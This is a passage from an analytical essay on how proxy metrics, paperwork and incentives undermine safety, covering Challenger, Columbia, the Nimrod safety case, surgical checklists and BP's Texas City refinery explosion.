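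Lund later tried to explain why he had changed his mind. For years Marshall had made Thiokol show that its motors were ready to fly, but that evening he found himself looking for proof that they were not. "We couldn't prove absolutely that that motor wouldn't work," he testified. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the Commission, pointed out to Boisjoly that he could never have met such a demand. Five of the joints held even on Challenger, so no engineer could have proved that they would all fail.

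Some participants denied that anyone had reversed the burden of proof. Robison, Boisjoly and colleagues quote Thiokol's Brian Russell, who thought the call was very much like an ordinary readiness review. Mason told investigators that Marshall's remarks made little difference to him, and Hardy testified that nobody had held back anyone who wanted to speak. According to the Los Angeles Times' *NASA Procedures Flawed, Panel Says*, NASA officials said they had rejected the engineers' data because it "didn't hold together". They had some grounds. The blow-by at 75°F was a real counterexample, and Mulloy could cite tests in which O-rings sealed at 30°F, though in a test device, not an actual joint.

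Marshall's managers were less demanding about the numbers that supported their own side. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at the launch site, understood that the motor was qualified only for temperatures from 40 to 90°F. He could see why NASA might question a limit of 53°F, but not why it would accept a launch below 40°F. Mulloy replied that the 40°F limit applied to the average temperature of the propellant, which was 55°F. McDonald told him this was "asinine". So much propellant insulates so well that a few hours at 100 below zero would hardly change its average temperature. This is a clear case of a metric displacing judgement, because the propellant reading was accurate and within its limit but was almost no help in judging the state of the thin rubber rings near the outside of the motor.

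On the morning of the launch, a crew inspecting the pad for ice pointed an infrared thermometer at the boosters and measured about 8°F near the bottom of the right-hand one. The crew did not report the reading because the launch rules set no limit for surface temperature, so it never reached the people who needed it. The fatal leak began in the lowest joint between segments on that booster.

### What a plot of the damaged flights left out

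In the second call, NASA and Thiokol managers considered the joint temperatures of the seven flights whose O-rings had suffered "thermal distress", meaning erosion, blow-by or excessive heating. The temperatures ranged from 53°F to 75°F. A plot of these flights shows nothing remarkable, since damage appears at both ends of the range. The Rogers Commission later added to the plot the flights that had come back with undamaged seals.

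| Joint temperature at launch | Flights with O-ring distress | Flights without | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 63°F or below | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| 66°F or above | 3 | 17 | 20 |

Damage occurred on 15% of the warmer flights and all of the colder ones. If the seven damaged flights had been scattered at random among the 24, the chance that they would include all four of the coldest would be about 1 in 300. The Commission concluded that distress was almost certain when a joint was colder than 65°F. The pattern also held when the Commission counted by air temperature, with distress on four of 21 launches at 61°F or above and on every launch below that (printed in the Los Angeles Times, 1986).

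All 24 flights had landed safely, so these counts measure only damage, and no statistical method could predict precisely what would happen more than 20 degrees below the coldest of those flights. But the remark about the 75°F launch had made temperature look irrelevant, and the counts would have rebutted it. Any organisation that files reports only when something goes wrong can easily make the same mistake, because people looking for a cause compare the failures only with one another.

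Edward Tufte, a specialist in the display of data, blamed the engineers for this in *Visual Explanations* (1997). Thiokol had prepared 13 charts for the conference, and none of them showed all the flights in order of temperature. Tufte called this "a scandalous discrepancy" between the engineers' task and the images they made for it. He thought they had the right theory but displayed the evidence too badly to persuade anyone. They also badly damaged their case by concentrating on blow-by in two flights, one launched at 53°F and the other at 75°F. Had they included erosion, the 53°F launch would have looked far worse, because the 75°F launch had none. Tufte wrote that "no one would have dared" to launch in such cold if they had seen the correct plot.

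Robison, Boisjoly and colleagues (2002), in *Representation and Misrepresentation*, replied that Tufte had misunderstood both what the engineers knew and what they feared. The engineers didn't have the launch temperatures for all the flights. They had asked for information to explain the massive blow-by (gas getting past the primary seal) of January 1985 and had not received it. They concentrated on blow-by because it was the event they feared, whereas Tufte's plot combined different kinds of damage into one score. The plot also mixed O-ring temperatures with air temperatures, which can differ considerably. At the January 1985 launch, the air had warmed to 64°F but the O-rings were still at 53°F.

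Boisjoly was defending his own conduct here, but the Commission's findings partly support him. Like Tufte, it concluded that a careful analysis would have revealed the link with cold, and it faulted both NASA and Thiokol for never doing one. They had neglected it for at least a year, and it was a lot to expect a few engineers to do it in the hours between the weather forecast and the evening call.

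Tufte's claim that a better chart would have stopped the launch is harder to accept. In February 1985, after the cold launch, Thiokol stated in an 18-page briefing that low temperature made blow-by more likely and that the next flight could behave the same way, but concluded that the condition was acceptable. The version that reached NASA's top-level review was one page long and did not mention temperature. A plot of all the flights would have been much more striking than a sentence in a briefing, but at that stage Thiokol and Marshall had accepted the link with cold and had flown anyway.

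### How damage became normal

The original designers expected no hot gas to touch the O-rings. On the shuttle's second flight, in 1981, gas burned 0.053 inches into one of them. By March 1984 Marshall was telling reviewers that erosion could reach at most 0.090 inches, and that a seal missing 0.095 inches had held in a laboratory test. This left a margin of about 5%, and the reviewers approved the next flight. In April 1985 a primary O-ring in a nozzle joint eroded by 0.171 inches, although the latest model had predicted no more than 0.070. In response, Mulloy's office imposed a formal launch constraint, then waived it for six flights in a row. Feynman compared the reasoning to Russian roulette, because each flight that survived made the next seem safer.

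In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan called this process the *normalisation of deviance*. People see a departure from what the design was supposed to do, find that it did no harm, and come to accept it. The next departure then looks small because they compare it with the last one instead of the design. A precise limit can encourage this. Once engineers had a figure for tolerable erosion, a burnt seal could be judged "within the data base" of earlier flights, and reviewers had little reason to discuss it.

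Vaughan argued that Marshall's managers mostly followed safety rules and that each decision seemed reasonable given the one before. She rejected the common view that they knowingly broke the rules to keep to a schedule. Her dissent is valuable because, as Andrew Dunar and Stephen Waring note in *Power to Explore*, their history of Marshall, the Commission's interpretation has dominated discussion of the accident. She also argued that NASA's engineering culture had long required quantitative arguments, and that Thiokol's engineers shared this standard and knew their case fell short of it. By that standard, Boisjoly's observations of black grease counted as impressions, however expert they were.

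Lund remembered the demand for proof as something new, but both accounts could be right. NASA had always expected rigorous data from people who wanted to fly. When Marshall's managers applied the same standard to people who wanted to wait, a rule that had protected crews began to put them at risk.

A desire to close old problems also played a part. Russell testified that in December 1985 a director at Marshall wanted to close problems that had been open for six months or more, including O-ring erosion. Russell's task force was still looking for a solution, but he wrote the request for closure. When the chairman asked why, he answered, "Because I was asked to do it." On 23 January, five days before the launch, someone marked the problem as closed in Marshall's tracking system, so it did not come up as an open constraint in Challenger's readiness review. Mulloy said that the entry was an error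 and that he had intended to keep the problem open.

### Columbia and the images nobody took

Seventeen years later, NASA engineers again had to prove a danger they could not measure (Columbia Accident Investigation Board, 2003, *Report*, vol. 1). On 16 January 2003, about 82 seconds after Columbia lifted off, a piece of insulating foam broke off the external fuel tank and struck the left wing. Film of the launch showed the impact but not the damage. Engineers formed a Debris Assessment Team, and over the first week people working on the problem made three separate requests for pictures of the shuttle in orbit, which the Department of Defense might have been able to take.

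Linda Ham, who chaired the mission's management team, asked colleagues whether anyone had a formal requirement for the images, but she did not ask the Debris Assessment Team. When she found none, she had the effort to obtain them stopped. The engineers then learned that they would need to show a "mandatory need". They wanted the images to find out how serious the damage was, but could not get them without first showing that it was serious. The Board saw this as the same reversal Boisjoly had described in 1986, in which engineers had to prove that the shuttle was unsafe.

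Rodney Rocha, one of the team's leaders, wrote an email calling the refusal wrong and "bordering on irresponsible". He showed it to a colleague but never sent it, because he did not want to jump the chain of command. His reason closely resembles Detert and Edmondson's rule against going over the boss's head. Ham had said in a meeting that there was probably not much anyone could do about damage during the flight. A NASA study later requested by the Board found that a rescue by another shuttle, though very risky, might have been feasible if managers had known of the damage early enough.

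Columbia differs in one respect, because the engineers trusted their judgement over an alarming number. The team used a computer model called Crater to estimate how deeply the foam might have cut into the wing's heat-resistant tiles, and it predicted a cut deeper than the tiles were thick. The engineers discounted this result because Crater usually overestimated damage. But they had little experience on which to base that judgement, since the foam was about 640 times larger than the debris in the model's test data. The slide that presented this analysis to managers had a reassuring title about the model's conservatism, and the warning that the flight was far outside the test data came near the bottom. Tufte also criticised the slide, and the Board printed his analysis.

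NASA was also working towards a target date, having promised to launch a section of the International Space Station called Node 2 by 19 February 2004. Managers received a screen saver that counted down the days, hours, minutes and seconds. Foam had come off the same part of the tank in October 2002, and managers had let the next shuttle fly without first resolving the problem. Foam strikes had become a routine repair job, much as O-ring erosion had. Managers could not see Columbia's wing, and treating the Columbia strike as a danger would have threatened the flights needed to reach Node 2. Columbia broke up on its return to Earth on 1 February 2003, and its seven astronauts died.

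### Schedule, proof and rewards

Vaughan helped to prepare the chapter in which the Board drew the comparison with Challenger, so its agreement with her about the normalisation of deviance is not independent confirmation. Investigators also studied these two decisions so closely because people died. Over more than a hundred shuttle flights, managers must have overruled many engineers who feared failures that never happened, but nobody has collected those cases for comparison. The accidents can therefore show how a demand for proof defeats a sound objection, but not how often this happens or how many unsound objections the same demand filters out.

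Both cases involved a tight schedule and a restrictive rule about evidence, so it is hard to say how much each contributed. In the first call on 27 January, Thiokol's engineers suggested delaying only until noon or the afternoon. A manager with no schedule to protect might have agreed to that without being convinced by their data. A manager under the same pressure might also have waited if the rule had required Thiokol to show that the seals would work at 26°F, because Thiokol couldn't show that either. NASA has since given engineers formal ways to dissent, which change the rule but not the schedule.

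Neither investigation can isolate the effect of individual rewards such as bonuses or promotions, because neither compared managers whose pay depended on the launch date with managers whose pay did not. The Commission found that Thiokol's managers reversed their position "to accommodate a major customer", which is a company's motive and may also have been a personal one. Boisjoly had warned in July 1985 that NASA might give the booster contract to a competitor, but he was using this to argue for fixing the seals. The battery company manager's bonus depended on his decision, but Mulloy and Ham may have reached theirs without such an incentive.

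## When does completed paperwork take the place of safety analysis?

In January 1986, someone at Marshall marked the O-ring erosion problem as closed without any change to the seals, and it dropped out of Challenger's readiness review. Senior people in any large organisation depend on such entries because they can't inspect every part themselves. The entries are useful as long as somebody has done the work behind them, but if the organisation gives people credit for the entries, people may complete them without doing that work.

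A *safety case* is a documented argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. People have come close to constructing safety cases by ticking boxes, although in principle an argument cannot be made that way and should therefore be harder to fake.

### What a safety case is for

To write a safety case, engineers list the ways a system could kill or injure someone. For each hazard, they estimate how likely and how severe the harm would be, set out what prevents it, and give evidence that the prevention works. Someone with authority then accepts the remaining risk or has the design changed.

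The manager at the battery company was satisfied with forty passed tests. A safety case would have required the company to explain why those tests covered whatever might happen to a pack before it reached a ward, and the unheated storeroom would have been an obvious gap in that explanation. Lord Cullen, the judge who led the inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash, wrote that safety cases were meant to be "an aid to thinking about risk, not an end in themselves" (quoted in Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities*).

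A customer can see whether a safety document has arrived, how thick it is and who has signed it, but not the thinking behind it, so the document becomes a proxy metric for the analysis. Charles Haddon-Cave, then a barrister, saw the results when he investigated the loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft. *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (Haddon-Cave, 2017) describes military safety cases that consultants made long for "invoice justification" and to give them a "thud factor". Some of the consultants had never visited the aircraft they were writing about, and in some firms secretaries did the writing. Trivial hazards got as much attention as catastrophic ones.

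Cullen had heard similar complaints about the railways. An assistant chief inspector told him that using outside consultants to produce safety cases was "completely ineffective", while executives who had involved their own staff were surprised at how much the staff contributed.

### The Nimrod safety case

The Nimrod was a reconnaissance aircraft derived from the Comet airliner, and the RAF had flown it since 1969. On 2 September 2006, Nimrod XV230 was flying over Helmand in Afghanistan. In *Leadership & Culture, Principles & Professionalism, Simplicity & Safety*, Haddon-Cave (2013) recounts that the crew received fire and smoke warnings within 90 seconds of finishing air-to-air refuelling. The fire was in a part of the lower fuselage that they could not reach and that had no automatic extinguisher. Six minutes after the first warning, the aircraft exploded, killing all 14 people aboard.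 Fuel had escaped and touched a duct carrying air at about 400°C.

Haddon-Cave's official report, *The Nimrod Review* (2009), traces the danger in the Nimrod to design changes in about 1969, 1979 and 1989. The danger had therefore existed for years when engineers began writing the aircraft's safety case in April 2001. They finished in March 2005, at a cost of more than £400,000, according to a passage of the report in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*.

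The manufacturer, BAE Systems, carried out the first two phases of the work, and the Ministry of Defence's Nimrod Integrated Project Team, which managed the aircraft's upkeep, carried out the third. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, was the independent adviser. The report's executive summary, available as Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, describes their roles.

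BAE Systems left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified". For many of these, it only vaguely recommended further work. H73, the risk of a catastrophic fire from the hot duct, was in both categories. At handover meetings in 2004 the company gave the impression that it had finished and "deliberately did not disclose to its customer the scale of the hazards" still open. QinetiQ signed off the work "without even having read any of the BAE Systems Reports". The ministry's team did not read them carefully either, and later classified H73 as "Tolerable", which Haddon-Cave thought was plainly wrong.

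He blamed a "general malaise" in which nearly everyone involved assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. The safety case then became "essentially a paperwork and 'tickbox' exercise". To people who believed they already knew the answer, a long investigation was a formality, so it made sense to finish it quickly. But those 30 years had included fuel leaks, and in November 2004 the hot duct ruptured on another Nimrod. Like the shuttle's O-ring damage, these events seemed less alarming because the aircraft had survived them.

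The people best placed to doubt the assumption had no part in preparing the safety case. In his 2017 speech, Haddon-Cave said that none of the personnel or engineers at RAF Kinloss, where the fleet was based, helped to draw it up, and that very few knew it existed. He also called the case "entirely outsourced", which oversimplifies, because the ministry's own team did the third phase and misjudged the fatal hazard.

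Haddon-Cave concluded that a careful safety case would have prevented the accident. This cannot be tested, but it is more plausible than most such claims because someone had already recorded the danger and given it a number, so the engineers did not have to discover it. BAE Systems' *Statement in response to Haddon-Cave Report into loss of Nimrod XV230* (2009) accepts "full responsibility" and apologises, but it describes failings in how the company applied its internal procedures, which is much milder than deliberate non-disclosure.

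### Who gained from a finished case

BAE Systems was selling the safety case, and the customer's signature marked its completion, so the company had a commercial reason to present the case as finished. But Haddon-Cave's remark about invoices concerns military safety cases in general, so it is not evidence that anyone at BAE Systems earned more by finishing this one.

The evidence about the ministry's side is much fuller. In April 2000 its new Defence Logistics Organisation, to which the Nimrod team belonged, adopted a "Strategic Goal" of cutting the cost of its output by 20% in five years. The report's chapter *Cuts, Change, Dilution and Distraction* quotes General Sir Sam Cowan, the organisation's first chief, on where that figure came from: "It comes entirely from me." He added that it could have been 15% or 25%. He made no overall assessment of how the target might affect safety.

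The ministry deducted the expected savings from budgets at the start of each year, so a team that failed to find them ran short of money. By mid-2002 the organisation had more than 900 cost-reduction initiatives, but it was still far behind, having cut costs by 5.6% with nearly half the time gone. Its leaders responded by demanding faster savings and accepting a proposal to cut staff by 20–40%. Cowan's successor, Air Chief Marshal Sir Malcolm Pledger, admitted he had "no idea" whether the target was achievable. He thought an officer in his position should "salute smartly and get on with it".

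Officers who delivered savings could expect promotion. "The zealots were on the fast track," Haddon-Cave wrote. A former project team leader told him it was "a heinous crime to go above your resource totals". A retired senior officer recalled that airworthiness had once come first, but by 2004 anyone who wanted promotion had to keep the budget under control. Haddon-Cave found that the Nimrod team's leader, George Baber, and his colleague Michael Eagles were preoccupied with savings and reorganisation, and gave "materially less priority and personal attention" to the safety case than they should have. Baber said he had felt "abandoned" when the ministry removed the level of airworthiness supervision above him.

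This looks very much like the multitask problem. The ministry could measure the team's savings to the pound, but it had no comparable measure of how carefully the team had thought about fire. It could only tell whether the safety case was finished.

In July 1998 a team reviewing the Nimrod's airworthiness had already warned the ministry of a conflict between shrinking resources and growing demands on an old aircraft. Like Boisjoly's observation of black grease, what the crews had seen was not treated as data. The notes of a meeting that September describe the team's concerns as "uninformed, crew-room level, emotive comment lacking substantive evidence and focus".

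Cowan disputed that his target amounted to cuts, calling it aspirational and saying that each measure under it would have its own risk assessment. Haddon-Cave replied that people lower down took it as an order, and I think the promotions and budget deductions support him. His dating of the decline is more open to question. *The validity of the Nimrod Review (2009)*, a critic's website, argues that the ministry was already running down its airworthiness system before 1998 and that Haddon-Cave disregarded audits showing this. If so, the target worsened existing neglect.

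The savings target also can't explain the conduct of BAE Systems, which did not have to meet it. Haddon-Cave claimed only that the pressures "go some way to explaining" the failures of Baber and Eagles. People convinced that the aircraft was safe might have skimmed the reports even with plenty of time and money.

### Checks that cannot bring bad news

Reviewers can sign a document they haven't read only if nobody checks more than the signature. In *The Audit Society* (1997), the British accounting scholar Michael Power explained how organisations reach this point. Auditing spread from company accounts to hospitals, universities and other public services in the 1980s and 1990s. An auditor usually can't judge a surgeon's operation or a lecturer's seminar, so she examines the organisation's system for controlling quality, a practice Power calls the "control of control". The organisation responds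 by producing records that an auditor can examine.

Power thought auditing could go wrong in two ways. In *decoupling*, a specialist office produces the records while everyone else works as before, so auditors learn little about the work. In *colonisation*, the audit's requirements change the work itself, and people do more of what leaves a record. The Nimrod case is an example of decoupling, because the people who maintained the aircraft hardly knew about the document that described its hazards. Power was interpreting a broad social change and did not measure how many audits are empty. The same weakness did appear at Ladbroke Grove, where a former railway inspector complained that auditors "tended to chase paper trails" and seldom asked whether the safety case was any good.

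*Probative Blindness and False Assurance about Safety* (Rae and Alexander, 2017) describes safety activities that make people more confident that a system is safe without giving them a good reason to be. A useful way to recognise such an activity is to ask whether it would have turned out differently if the system were dangerous.

Suppose a manager thinks an aircraft is 90% likely to be safe and asks a reviewer to examine its safety case.

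| What the reviewer does with unsafe aircraft | Chance that the aircraft is safe, once he has signed |
|---|---|
| Signs for all of them | 90% |
| Refuses half | 95% |
| Refuses nine in ten | 99% |

The table assumes that the reviewer always signs for safe aircraft. In the first row, his signature should not affect the manager's opinion. A reviewer who signs without reading belongs in that row, however expert he is. The manager may see the signature, wrongly assume that the reviewer belongs in the last row, and stop worrying. Haddon-Cave wrote that the misleading handover left the ministry's and QinetiQ's representatives "lulled into a false sense of security".

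Rae and Provan (2019), in *Safety Work versus the Safety of Work*, suggest that such activities serve other purposes, which may explain why organisations keep paying for them even though they reveal so little. *Safety work* is whatever an organisation does in the name of safety, such as audits, meetings, training and risk assessments. The *safety of work* is whether the people doing the job, and anyone else nearby, avoid harm. Some safety work changes physical conditions, for instance by putting an extinguisher beside a hot duct. Much of the rest shows regulators and customers that the organisation is managing safety, keeps an administrative system running, or expresses a shared belief that safety matters.

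Rae and Provan do not treat all this as hypocrisy. A company that can't satisfy its regulator will lose its licence, however safe its operations are, and a meeting about safety may remind people to be careful. But an organisation can keep doing safety work for these reasons, and promote people for doing the work well, without finding out whether it prevents harm. Their paper offers a theory of why this happens, but a manager can't use it to identify which of her own forms are worthless.

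### More training than days

People sometimes sign for work they have not done because they did not have time to do it. In 2002 Leonard Wong of the US Army War College added up the training the Army required of its companies, units of roughly a hundred or more soldiers. It came to 297 days a year, but the companies had only 256 days available. Even a commander who made full use of those days would have missed about 14% of the requirement.

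For *Lying to Ourselves* (2015), Wong and Gerras talked to captains, majors, colonels and staff at Army headquarters about how officers dealt with demands like this. Many officers at first denied submitting false reports, then described doing so in gentler terms, such as "checking the box". Wong and Gerras explain this by *ethical fading*, in which people stop seeing a decision as a moral one. After certifying enough training that never took place, an officer no longer thinks of his signature as a statement that could be true or false.

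Senior officers helped keep the system going because they too had superiors who expected full compliance. A commander who honestly reported 86% would have stood out among colleagues who reported 100%, so everyone could doubt the figures and still pass them on.

Overload can therefore lead otherwise conscientious people to comply only on paper. It also leaves an important judgement to the wrong people. A junior officer privately decides which 41 days of training to leave out, while headquarters sees only reports that everyone has completed everything. Wong and Gerras recommended that the Army impose fewer requirements and accept honest reports of failing to meet them.

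Their evidence comes from conversations, so it can't show what proportion of reports were false. Most of the training also had little to do with analysing technical hazards. But the Nimrod team was in a similar position. It had to find savings, carry out a reorganisation, support wars in Afghanistan and Iraq, and keep an old aircraft flying because its replacement was late. Fining or retraining people in that position would not give them time to read the reports.

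### The case against arguing that a system is safe

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, thinks the safety case has a more basic flaw. In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011), she argues that it invites *confirmation bias*, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes and to discount the rest. Engineers whose job is to show that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is. She wants them to try to show that it is unsafe, as traditional hazard analysis does.

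Haddon-Cave accepted much of this. He called many military safety cases "self-fulfilling prophesies" and recommended the name "Risk Cases" instead. He also agreed with John McDermid and Tim Kelly, two specialists at the University of York, that a safety case should argue that "the risks are controlled" and indicate where they are not.

Defenders of safety cases reply that a good one places each claim beside its evidence, so that a critical reader can find the claims that have none. Kelly, who wrote an article on the traps of safety cases, insisted on having someone with the skill to challenge the assumptions as well as someone to write the case. He thought the worst trap was to make the document the aim, and he also warned that elaborate diagrams of an argument can impress people into trusting it. Haddon-Cave still regarded the method as "invaluable", and compared a good safety case to the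 Pompidou Centre in Paris, whose pipes and ducts are on the outside.

The Nimrod case provides evidence for both sides. The ministry's team expected the aircraft to be safe and decided that a catastrophic fire hazard was tolerable, which fits Leveson's criticism well. BAE Systems' work fits it less well, because the company left H73 open and did not convince itself that the hazard was under control. Anyone who read the reports could have seen the gap. A more sceptical hazard analysis, of the kind Leveson favours, could also have gone unread.

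Leveson's argument is strongest when the writers of a safety case sincerely try to do a good job, since careful people are also prone to confirmation bias. She pointed out that there was little evidence on whether safety cases work, and a trial seems hard to run because the accidents they are meant to prevent are so rare. A simpler kind of paperwork can be tested in surgery, where complications are common enough to count.

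### The surgical checklist

The World Health Organization's surgical checklist has 19 items. The team stops before the anaesthetic, before the first incision and before the patient leaves the operating theatre to confirm such things as the patient's identity, the site of the operation and whether all the instruments and sponges are accounted for. *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality in a Global Population* (Haynes et al., 2009) compared patients before and after eight hospitals in eight countries introduced the checklist. Ontario later made checklists compulsory, and *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach et al., 2014) compared the three months before each of 101 hospitals adopted one with the three months after.

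| | Haynes and colleagues | Urbach and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Hospitals | 8 | 101 |
| Before the checklist | 3,733 patients | 109,341 procedures |
| After the checklist | 3,955 patients | 106,370 procedures |
| Deaths | 1.5% → 0.8% | 0.71% → 0.65% |
| Complications | 11.0% → 7.0% | 3.86% → 3.82% |

Deaths fell by nearly half in the eight hospitals. In Ontario they fell by about 8%, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.07), and complications barely changed. Ontario's result is compatible with anything from a 20% reduction in the odds of death to a slight increase, which rules out a benefit as large as the one in the eight hospitals.

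Lucian Leape, a surgeon and authority on patient safety, thought staff in Ontario had probably not really used the checklist. The hospitals reported their own compliance, which they put at almost 100%, and the province published the figures. A nurse can tick all the boxes after the surgeon has left. If he was right, Ontario had repeated the Nimrod problem on a small scale, with a target for completed forms and nobody checking what happened in the operating theatre.

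There are possible explanations other than staff ticking boxes without doing the checks. Ontario's patients were already much less likely to die, and its hospitals may already have been doing most of what the checklist asks. Three months may have been too short for teams to learn to use it well. The earlier study may also have overestimated the benefit. Its hospitals had chosen to take part, local teams both trained the staff and collected data on them, and there was no comparison group to show whether results were improving anyway. Urbach and colleagues had no comparison group either, but they studied nearly every hospital in the province, rather than only those that volunteered.

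Haynes and colleagues measured whether staff took six basic precautions, including giving antibiotics at the right time. The share of patients who received all six rose from 34% to 57%. Ontario had no equivalent measure, so its data can't show whether staff ignored the checklist or used it without much effect.

*Effect of the World Health Organization Checklist on Patient Outcomes* (Haugen and colleagues, 2015) reports a randomised trial in Norway that introduced the checklist to surgical departments at two hospitals in random order, which helps to separate its effect from general improvement over time. Complications fell from 19.9% to 11.5%. Results from two hospitals don't explain what happened in 101 others, but the 19-item checklist apparently can help patients, rather than just add paperwork, when a team uses it during the operation. If a surgeon learns then that nobody has given the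 antibiotic, there is still time to wait before cutting. At the Nimrod handover, the people accepting the work did not know that hazard H73 was still open, so nobody had to stop for it.

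## What happened when hazardous industries paid people for good numbers?

Companies that run refineries and drilling rigs have often included a safety figure, usually the worker injury rate, in their pay formulas, so that people earn more when it improves. The Nimrod team's leaders were under pressure to save money, but nobody has shown that they earned a bonus for finishing the safety case.

American companies calculate this rate from definitions set by OSHA, the federal workplace safety regulator:

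injury rate = recordable injuries × 200,000 ÷ hours worked.

An injury is *recordable* if it needs more than first aid, knocks the worker unconscious, or keeps her from work or her usual duties. The rate is the number of recordable injuries per 200,000 hours worked, which is roughly the number per hundred full-time workers per year.

### How much of an injury rate is luck

A site with 50 full-time workers logs about 100,000 hours a year. If one of them cuts a finger and needs stitches, the site's rate for the year is 1 × 200,000 ÷ 100,000, or 2.0. The rate can't fall between 0 and 2.0, so a manager can meet a target of 1.0 only if nobody has a recordable injury all year. At a company with 10,000 workers, the same cut finger would add 0.01. The manager of the small site therefore has a strong reason to hope that the worker will accept a bandage instead of stitches, because the rate would then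 stay at zero.

*The Statistical Invalidity of TRIR as a Measure of Safety Performance* (Hallowell, Quashne and colleagues, 2020) examines how much a total recordable incident rate (TRIR) reveals even when everyone reports honestly. It treats each hour of work as a tiny, independent chance of an injury, then calculates the range of underlying rates compatible with a given record. For one injury in 200,000 hours, the 95% range runs from 0.18 to 5.66 injuries per 200,000 hours. If the same company has two injuries in the next 200,000 hours, its rate has doubled, but chance could easily produce that difference.

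The same model can show what a bonus would reward. Suppose a company pays it at any site of 100 workers with no more than one recordable injury in the year.

| Site's underlying injury rate | Chance that it earns the bonus |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 91% |
| 1.0 | 74% |
| 2.0 | 41% |

The most dangerous of these sites has four times the underlying rate of the safest, yet would still collect the bonus about two years in five. A site at the middle rate would miss it about one year in four without changing anything it does. The payments favour safer sites in the long run, but a manager who looks at a single year can easily draw the wrong lesson.

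Injury rates are steadier in larger workforces, though perhaps not as steady as people assume. Hallowell and colleagues compare a company with 7 injuries in 980,000 hours, a rate of 1.4, with one that had 24 injuries in 6 million hours, a rate of 0.8. The two records are statistically indistinguishable, although the second looks nearly twice as safe. Most of the second company's range, 0.54 to 1.19, lies within the first company's range of 0.69 to 2.95. To report a rate of 1.0 accurately to one decimal place, a company would need about 300 million hours of work, or 150,000 full-time employees for a year.

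They also analysed monthly records from ten companies in construction and related industries over 15 years. Their best model predicted the observed rate in only 2–4% of trials, so they concluded that the rate is "96-98% random". They found no association between the injury rate and deaths.

These empirical results deserve more caution than the arithmetic. A model's failure to predict a rate doesn't prove that the unexplained variation is luck, since the model may be missing something that matters. Deaths are also so rare that a real association could be hard to detect. Hallowell and colleagues give the size of their data as 3.26 trillion hours of work, which would require ten companies to have employed about 109 million full-time workers between them for the whole 15 years. Billions would be more plausible than trillions, but the peer-reviewed version, published in 2021, repeats the number.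 The calculated ranges don't depend on that figure.

### Texas City's improving figures

The injury rate has another weakness besides chance. A company can substantially reduce injuries and still become more likely to have an explosion, because preventing each takes different precautions. Goggles and handrails don't stop a corroded pipe from leaking. Engineers use the term *process safety* for preventing fires, explosions and releases, as distinct from everyday injuries to workers.

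On 23 March 2005, operators restarting a unit at BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, overfilled a tower with flammable liquid. The liquid escaped through a vent stack and formed a vapour cloud, which an idling vehicle probably ignited. The explosion killed 15 people and injured 180, most of whom had no need to be near the unit during a start-up.

The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007) reports that half of the bonus at BP's refinery depended on measures of "cost leadership" and a tenth on safety. In 2003 and 2004 the only safety measure in the formula was the recordable injury rate, which excludes deaths. Managers' performance contracts covered deaths, injuries, days off work and vehicle accidents, but had no measure of process safety.

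A small process safety group at the BP refinery tracked inspections, relief valve tests, and whether people had completed the repairs and changes that earlier reviews had called for. In 2002 the refinery completed 95% of these repairs and changes, against a target of 90%. BP removed this measure from the bonus formula in 2003, and by 2004 the completion rate had fallen to 79%. The group's manager thought the removal explained the fall. Over the same two years, annual escapes of hazardous material from equipment rose from 399 to 607.

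This looks like the multitask problem, in which people move effort away from work that has stopped earning them money. One site's figures before and after a change can't establish that, because the refinery was also short of money and had five plant managers between 2001 and 2003. Some of the actions counted in the 95% may also have been closed before the work was done, since people who earn a bonus for closing actions have a reason to close them early. The count of escapes is better evidence that the plant was deteriorating, because it is harder to distort than a count of closed actions.

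In 1999 BP told its refineries to cut their cash costs by 25%. One refinery's leader thought this was unsafe and refused to make the full cut, but Texas City came close to the target by cutting training courses, inspectors and maintenance. After a fire there in March 2004, BP's investigators reported "intimidation to meet schedule and budget" and warned that the incentives might encourage people to hide mistakes. BP asked for another 25% cut in 2005, and Texas City's leader got less than half of it restored.

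People at the refinery understood the danger. Late in 2004, consultants from the Telos Group surveyed 1,080 employees and interviewed 112. Workers said managers worried too much about seat belts and too little about catastrophes. The consultants observed that managers were judged on injuries "on their current watch", whereas neglected equipment might not cause harm until someone else was in charge. On 15 March 2005, the refinery's safety plan included a warning that the refinery would probably kill someone within 12 to 18 months. Two days later, the refinery's leader told supervisors that the year's safety performance so far "may be the best ever", and thanked them for helping to raise everyone's bonus.

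He had read the consultants' report and accepted it, so he can't have thought the refinery was in good condition. The effect of the injury rate is clearer among senior executives. A BP vice president responsible for safety in refining said that they had considered intervening further at Texas City but had not done so because the injury rate was improving. Deciding whether to intervene in a refinery with three deaths in 2004 and hundreds of leaks required judgement, but by his account the executives based the decision on the injury rate.

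BP had reason to know that days away from work were not a good indicator of process safety. Three of its engineers, including Texas City's process safety manager, had said so in 2004 when they published the lessons of accidents at the company's Grangemouth refinery in Scotland.

The safety board inferred that the focus on injury rates had helped to hide the refinery's decline. Pay was connected to the explosion through years of decisions about maintenance, staffing and attention, and the board did not claim that anyone overfilled the tower to earn a bonus. A danger could grow without affecting the injury rate. In the five years before the explosion, the liquid in the tower rose beyond the range of the measuring instrument in more than three-quarters of start-ups. No operator reported this, and it injured nobody until March 2005.

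### Five refineries with one pay system

On the safety board's recommendation, BP also set up an outside inquiry, the BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007), known as the Baker panel after its chairman, the former US Secretary of State James Baker. Nancy Leveson, the critic of safety cases, was a member. BP funded the panel, whose charter barred it from assigning blame or looking for the root causes of the explosion. The panel still reached much the same view of the injury rate, finding that BP had "mistakenly interpreted" better injury figures as a sign of acceptable process safety across its American refineries.

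The panel could not determine whether BP had ever deliberately withheld resources from safety projects to save money, but the U.S. Chemical Safety Board linked budget cuts directly to the refinery's condition. These findings are compatible, because a general order to spend less can leave a safety project underfunded even if nobody chose to underfund it.

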